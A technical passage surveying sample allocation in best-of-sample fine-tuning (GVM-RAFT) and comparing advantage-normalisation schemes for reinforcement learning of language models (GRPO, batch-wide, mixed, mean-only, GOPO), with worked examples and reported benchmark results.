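where $G_i$ measures the typical size of the gradient from a correct answer to problem $i$. With the total number of samples fixed, this bound is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. A problem with a quarter of the pass rate gets twice as many samples, if the gradients are equally large.

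Some problems are beyond the policy altogether, so the published rule includes a correction that cuts their allocation:

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha / p_i^{\beta-1}}}$$

Yao and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 2$. With these values and equal gradient sizes, a problem with a pass rate of about 3% gets the most samples, and harder problems get fewer. The following table shows the split of 24 samples among the three example problems when every gradient size is 1.

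| Allocation | Samples (easy, medium, hard) | Expected correct answers | Variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal samples | 8, 8, 8 | 7.2, 4.0, 0.8 | 1.64 |
| Equal numbers of correct answers | 2.0, 3.7, 18.3 | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.64 |
| GVM-RAFT | 4.6, 6.2, 13.2 | 4.1, 3.1, 1.3 | 1.32 |

A perfectly balanced training set has the same variance bound as equal sampling, because so many samples go to the hard problem that too few are left for the other two. GVM-RAFT's allocation lowers the bound by about 19%, and nearly half of the correct answers still come from the easy problem. By this measure, the best training set is more balanced than the one from equal sampling, but not fully balanced.

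Developers don't know the pass rates in advance, so GVM-RAFT first draws pilot samples for each problem. With eight pilot samples, there is a 43% chance that none solves the hard problem, which then gets no further samples. With 32, the chance is about 3%. Yao and colleagues observed that larger pilots moved the budget toward harder problems. With 32 pilot samples on the smaller of their two models, GVM-RAFT had a lower training reward than RAFT++ but a higher test accuracy.

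They tested the allocation with RAFT++ and GRPO on two Qwen mathematics models, updating it every ten training steps. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | RAFT++ | RAFT++ with GVM | GRPO | GRPO with GVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 36.4% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 40.4% |
| 7 billion | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |

The smaller model gained 3.2 points with RAFT++ and 2.3 with GRPO. The larger one gained nothing with RAFT++ and less than a point with GRPO. Some of the smaller model's gain with RAFT++ may come from a looser upper limit on probability increases, which the runs with GVM also used. The looser limit had helped RAFT++ in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

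Yao and colleagues also report that on the smaller model, GVM-RAFT needed about half as many updates as RAFT++ with eight samples per problem, and about a quarter as many with 32. These figures leave out the pilot stage, which generates as many responses as the main stage. If the pilot responses are used only to estimate pass rates, GVM-RAFT generates about as many samples in total as RAFT++ with eight per problem, and about half as many with 32. It would still need fewer training updates, which take more compute per response than generating the same text without gradients.

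Newer methods differ on which problems should get the extra samples. Pilot-Commit, the 2026 procedure described earlier, favors problems with high variance $p(1-p)$, so it would prioritize the medium problem, while GVM-RAFT gives the most samples to the hard one. Part of the difference comes from the training method. Reinforcement learning uses both right and wrong answers, and a problem with an even mix supplies plenty of each, whereas fine-tuning needs correct answers, which are scarce on hard problems.

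Errors in the answer key limit how far developers can favor problems with low pass rates when allocating samples. If the key is wrong, a capable policy almost never matches it, so the problem looks extremely hard. A procedure that samples until it has enough "correct" answers would draw many samples for such a problem and then train the policy on the few responses that match the wrong answer. Yao and colleagues name label errors as one reason for their correction at very low pass rates, which keeps these problems from using up the available samples.

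## Per-prompt and batch-wide scaling in reinforcement learning

Best-of-sample fine-tuning either keeps or drops each response, while policy-gradient methods train on every response and give each one a weight. The weight's sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. As in best-of-sample fine-tuning, developers must choose whether to compare a response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt or with those of the whole batch.

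### Four ways to compute the weights

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares responses within a prompt. Let $r_{xi}$ be the reward of the $i$-th response to prompt $x$, and let $\bar r_x$ and $s_x$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt's responses. The weight is

$$A_{xi} = \frac{r_{xi} - \bar r_x}{s_x + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, replace both statistics with the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ of the whole batch:

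$$A_{xi} = \frac{r_{xi} - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

Like the simplest form of global ranking, this works with a single response per prompt.

Hu and colleagues also propose a mixed form for harder reasoning tasks. Developers first subtract each prompt's own mean, then divide all the results by one standard deviation for the batch:

$$A_{xi} = \frac{r_{xi} - \bar r_x}{s' + \epsilon}$$

Here $s'$ is the standard deviation of all the centered rewards. A fourth option, which a variant called Dr. GRPO uses, is to subtract the prompt's mean without dividing.

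### The same two prompts under each scheme

Suppose the policy writes four responses to each of two prompts. The rewards for prompt A are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and those for prompt B are 6.98, 6.99, 7.01 and 7.02. The spread for A is 100 times as wide, and B's rewards are 4 points higher on average.

| Scheme | Weights for A | Weights for B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
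| Whole batch | −1.75, −1.31, −0.44, 0.00 | 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.88 |
| Mixed | −1.79, −0.89, 0.89, 1.79 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Mean only | −2.00, −1.00, 1.00, 2.00 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 |

GRPO treats prompts A and B identically. Batch-wide scaling gives the worst response to B a large positive weight and the best response to A a weight of zero. The mixed form gives B's responses weights near zero because their rewards hardly differ.

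Batch-wide scaling is still less harmful here than global ranking would be. If developers kept the top half of this pool, they would train the model on all four responses to B and none to A. The batch-wide weights distinguish A's responses, with a gap of 1.75 between the best and the worst. The amount shared by all of B's weights, about 0.87, has no effect on average, since the policy gradient depends on rewards only through advantages, but it does add noise. If half of the variation in rewards lies between prompts, as it roughly did for the reward models in *Poolwise*, half of the variation in the batch-wide weights comes from the prompt rather than the response.

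This noise can be serious in practice. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite search queries and documents so that a search engine would match them better. Under batch-wide scaling, the weights depended mostly on the difficulty of the query, so the rewrites of one query often got all positive or all negative weights, and training went poorly.

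### Offsets and differences of scale

The four schemes differ in which changes to the rewards they cancel (ignoring $\epsilon$).

| Scheme | Offset on one prompt | Rescaling one prompt's rewards | Rescaling all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Whole batch | Changes the weights | Changes the weights | Cancels |
| Mixed | Cancels | Changes the weights | Cancels |
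| Mean only | Cancels | Changes the weights | Changes the weights |

The mixed form fully cancels a prompt offset only if developers compute the batch's standard deviation after centering. Some compute it from the raw rewards. In the example, B's higher level would then raise the divisor from 1.12 to 2.29, which would roughly halve every weight but keep their proportions the same.

Labellers may agree more on one kind of prompt than on another, which stretches a Bradley–Terry model's scores on the prompts where they agree more. Scaling each prompt's rewards to the same spread removes this spurious difference, but it also removes real differences, such as the wide spread on a prompt where the policy's responses range from terrible to excellent.

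If rewards are centered on their mean but not scaled, the size of the update depends on the units of the reward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) rejects mean-only centering because large rewards could make training unstable and small ones could make it slow. It also divides by the batch's standard deviation.

### Dividing a tiny spread by itself

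If all of B's rewards were exactly 7, GRPO would give every response a weight of zero. If one of them were 7.001, that response would get a weight of about 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The weights would be the same if that response had scored 107, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem in terms of signal and noise. Suppose each reward is the true value of the response plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards for one prompt is then roughly

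$$s_x^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(\text{true values}) + \tau^2$$

and division scales both parts up or down together. An error with a standard deviation of 0.02 would hardly affect A's weights, but it would be enough to produce B's whole spread. GRPO would nevertheless give B as much influence on the update as A.

In the search experiment, rewards lay between 0 and 1, and their random errors had a variance of only about 0.00001, or a typical error of about 0.003. When all the rewrites of a text were equally good, GRPO scaled these errors up into weights of ordinary size, and training failed. Subtracting the mean without dividing worked best, raising the quality of keyword search from 0.363 with the untrained model to 0.403. No alternative in the comparison exceeded 0.376. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, leaves out the division for the same reason.

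Pass-or-fail rewards limit the problem because the standard deviation can't be arbitrarily small when a prompt has both successes and failures. With eight responses, it is lowest, at 0.33, when only one response succeeds or only one fails. Its maximum is 0.5, so GRPO can scale up one prompt relative to another by at most a factor of about 1.5. With 16 responses, the limit is about 2.1.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with very large groups, GRPO would raise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, while mean-only centering would raise the average of $p$. Under GRPO, raising a prompt's success rate from 10% to 20%, or from 80% to 90%, would count about 1.4 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. GRPO therefore gives more weight to gains on the easiest and hardest problems than to gains on medium ones.

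### Controlled comparisons

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They subtracted each prompt's mean reward in every run and varied only the divisor. They used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs.

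| Divisor | 1.5B, easier GSM8K | 1.5B, harder GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

For the small model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked best, scoring 2 to 4 points higher than no division. For the larger model, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. That model solved 68% of its training problems at the start, so few problems produced a mix of right and wrong answers. In a separate experiment on harder problems, the per-prompt version scored highest on a held-out competition benchmark, but Ge and colleagues ran each scheme only once.

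Ge and colleagues attribute the small model's gain to step size. On problems with high reward variance, the gradient can change quickly as the policy moves, so smaller steps are safer. The gain can't come from correcting incomparable rewards, because a correct answer earned 1 on every problem.

Other comparisons on reasoning tasks found little difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested the same three divisors on an eight-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. All three performed similarly, and the researchers chose the batch's standard deviation because it was marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, also found no significant difference. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) replaced each question's standard deviation with a running average over all questions and found no significant difference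 either.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) favor the mixed form in *Part I*. On Qwen3 base models with four and eight billion parameters, it gave higher accuracy on mathematics than dividing by each prompt's standard deviation. They also found that removing the division helped on easy problems, where rewards soon became nearly identical, and made little difference on hard ones.

Training with both batch-wide scaling and a batch-wide mean often collapsed in their experiments when the rewards were 0 and 1, but recovered when they changed the rewards to −1 and 1. This change doubles every reward and subtracts 1, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the recovery must come from some other part of the training or from chance.

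Rewards from a preference model are a harder test because their spread can be arbitrarily small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with such a reward. Removing GRPO's division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error margins overlap. With right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics, removing the division neither helped nor hurt, as expected from the signal-and-noise argument.

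*GDPO* (2026) reports a counterexample in which a small Qwen2.5 model was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for using the required format. Over five runs, removing the division lowered average accuracy only from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76% to zero. The model improved on correctness but never learned the format. When several rewards are added together, the choice of divisor can evidently affect which of them the policy learns.

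Hu and colleagues tested fully batch-wide scaling with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. With one response per prompt, the method scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, about the same as GRPO's 46.8 with four responses. Prompt offsets in the reward model therefore didn't prevent the policy from learning, which fits the argument that they add noise but don't change the average direction of the update. In a separate experiment on mathematics with Python tools, the mixed form averaged 24.1% and GRPO 22.6%, but the two runs also used different penalties for moving away from the initial model.

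Hu and colleagues object that comparing samples within a prompt teaches the policy to beat its own other samples rather than to give good answers in general. The objection doesn't apply to subtracting the prompt's mean reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. It is a stronger objection to dividing by the prompt's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts.

### Ranks instead of magnitudes

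Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the size of the rewards altogether. Group ordinal policy optimization sorts a prompt's $G$ responses by reward and spaces their weights evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

$$A_{xi} = 2 - (\rho_{xi} - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where $\rho_{xi}$ is the response's rank, with 1 for the highest reward. Both prompts in the example get the weights −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. Any increasing transformation of one prompt's rewards leaves these weights unchanged, so GOPO has the same protection as local ranking.

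With only two responses per prompt, GRPO already works this way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then preserves only the sign of the reward difference, so the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1.

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt and rewards from preference models. They used GPT-5 to judge the summaries and chat responses, comparing policies trained for the same number of steps.

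- **Summaries of Reddit posts:** The 8B model trained with GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons at every checkpoint and temperature, and the 1.7B model also stayed ahead throughout. The 4B model led early, but its win rate was between 46% and 54% over the last three checkpoints.
- **Chat:** The results were mixed. The 8B model's win rate ranged from 46% to 59% and was above half in 17 of 24 comparisons.
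- **Instructions that a program can check:** The 1.7B model reached higher scores on IFEval than with GRPO, and reached them earlier.

On summaries and chat, GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Part of this speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses, the average squared weight is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues observed that GOPO moved the policy away from its starting point faster. They compared GOPO only with standard GRPO, so the results don't show whether ranks do better than centered rewards that aren't divided by the standard deviation, which had also beaten GRPO with a preference-based reward.

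The argument for ranks is that preference models learn which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. Suppose four responses score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, and the 10 is a mistake by the reward model. GRPO gives them weights of about −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, so the first three are weighted almost equally. GOPO still separates them, and its top weight can't exceed 2, however large the mistaken score is.

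However, ranks don't solve the problem of tiny spreads. In the example with prompts A and B, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer A's best response to its worst about 98% of the time, but B's best to its worst only about 51%. GOPO weights B's responses as strongly as A's, even though the reward model scores B's as practically tied.

Ranking can also penalize good responses. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), which uses ranks in a similar way, notes that a correct answer can get a negative weight just because the other answers in its group are better. It limits the weights to prevent this.

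Reward magnitudes matter most when one response is usually slightly better than another but occasionally much worse. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made models overconfident when they predicted random outcomes, while mean-only centering kept their predictions calibrated. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and the policy writes two forecasts, 80% and 95%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. When the event happens, the 95% forecast scores 0.17 higher, and when it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores 1.39 higher. On average, the 80% forecast scores 0.14 higher. But GRPO and GOPO give the better-scoring forecast the same weight regardless of the margin, so they favor the 95% forecast four times out of five and push the policy towards overconfidence.
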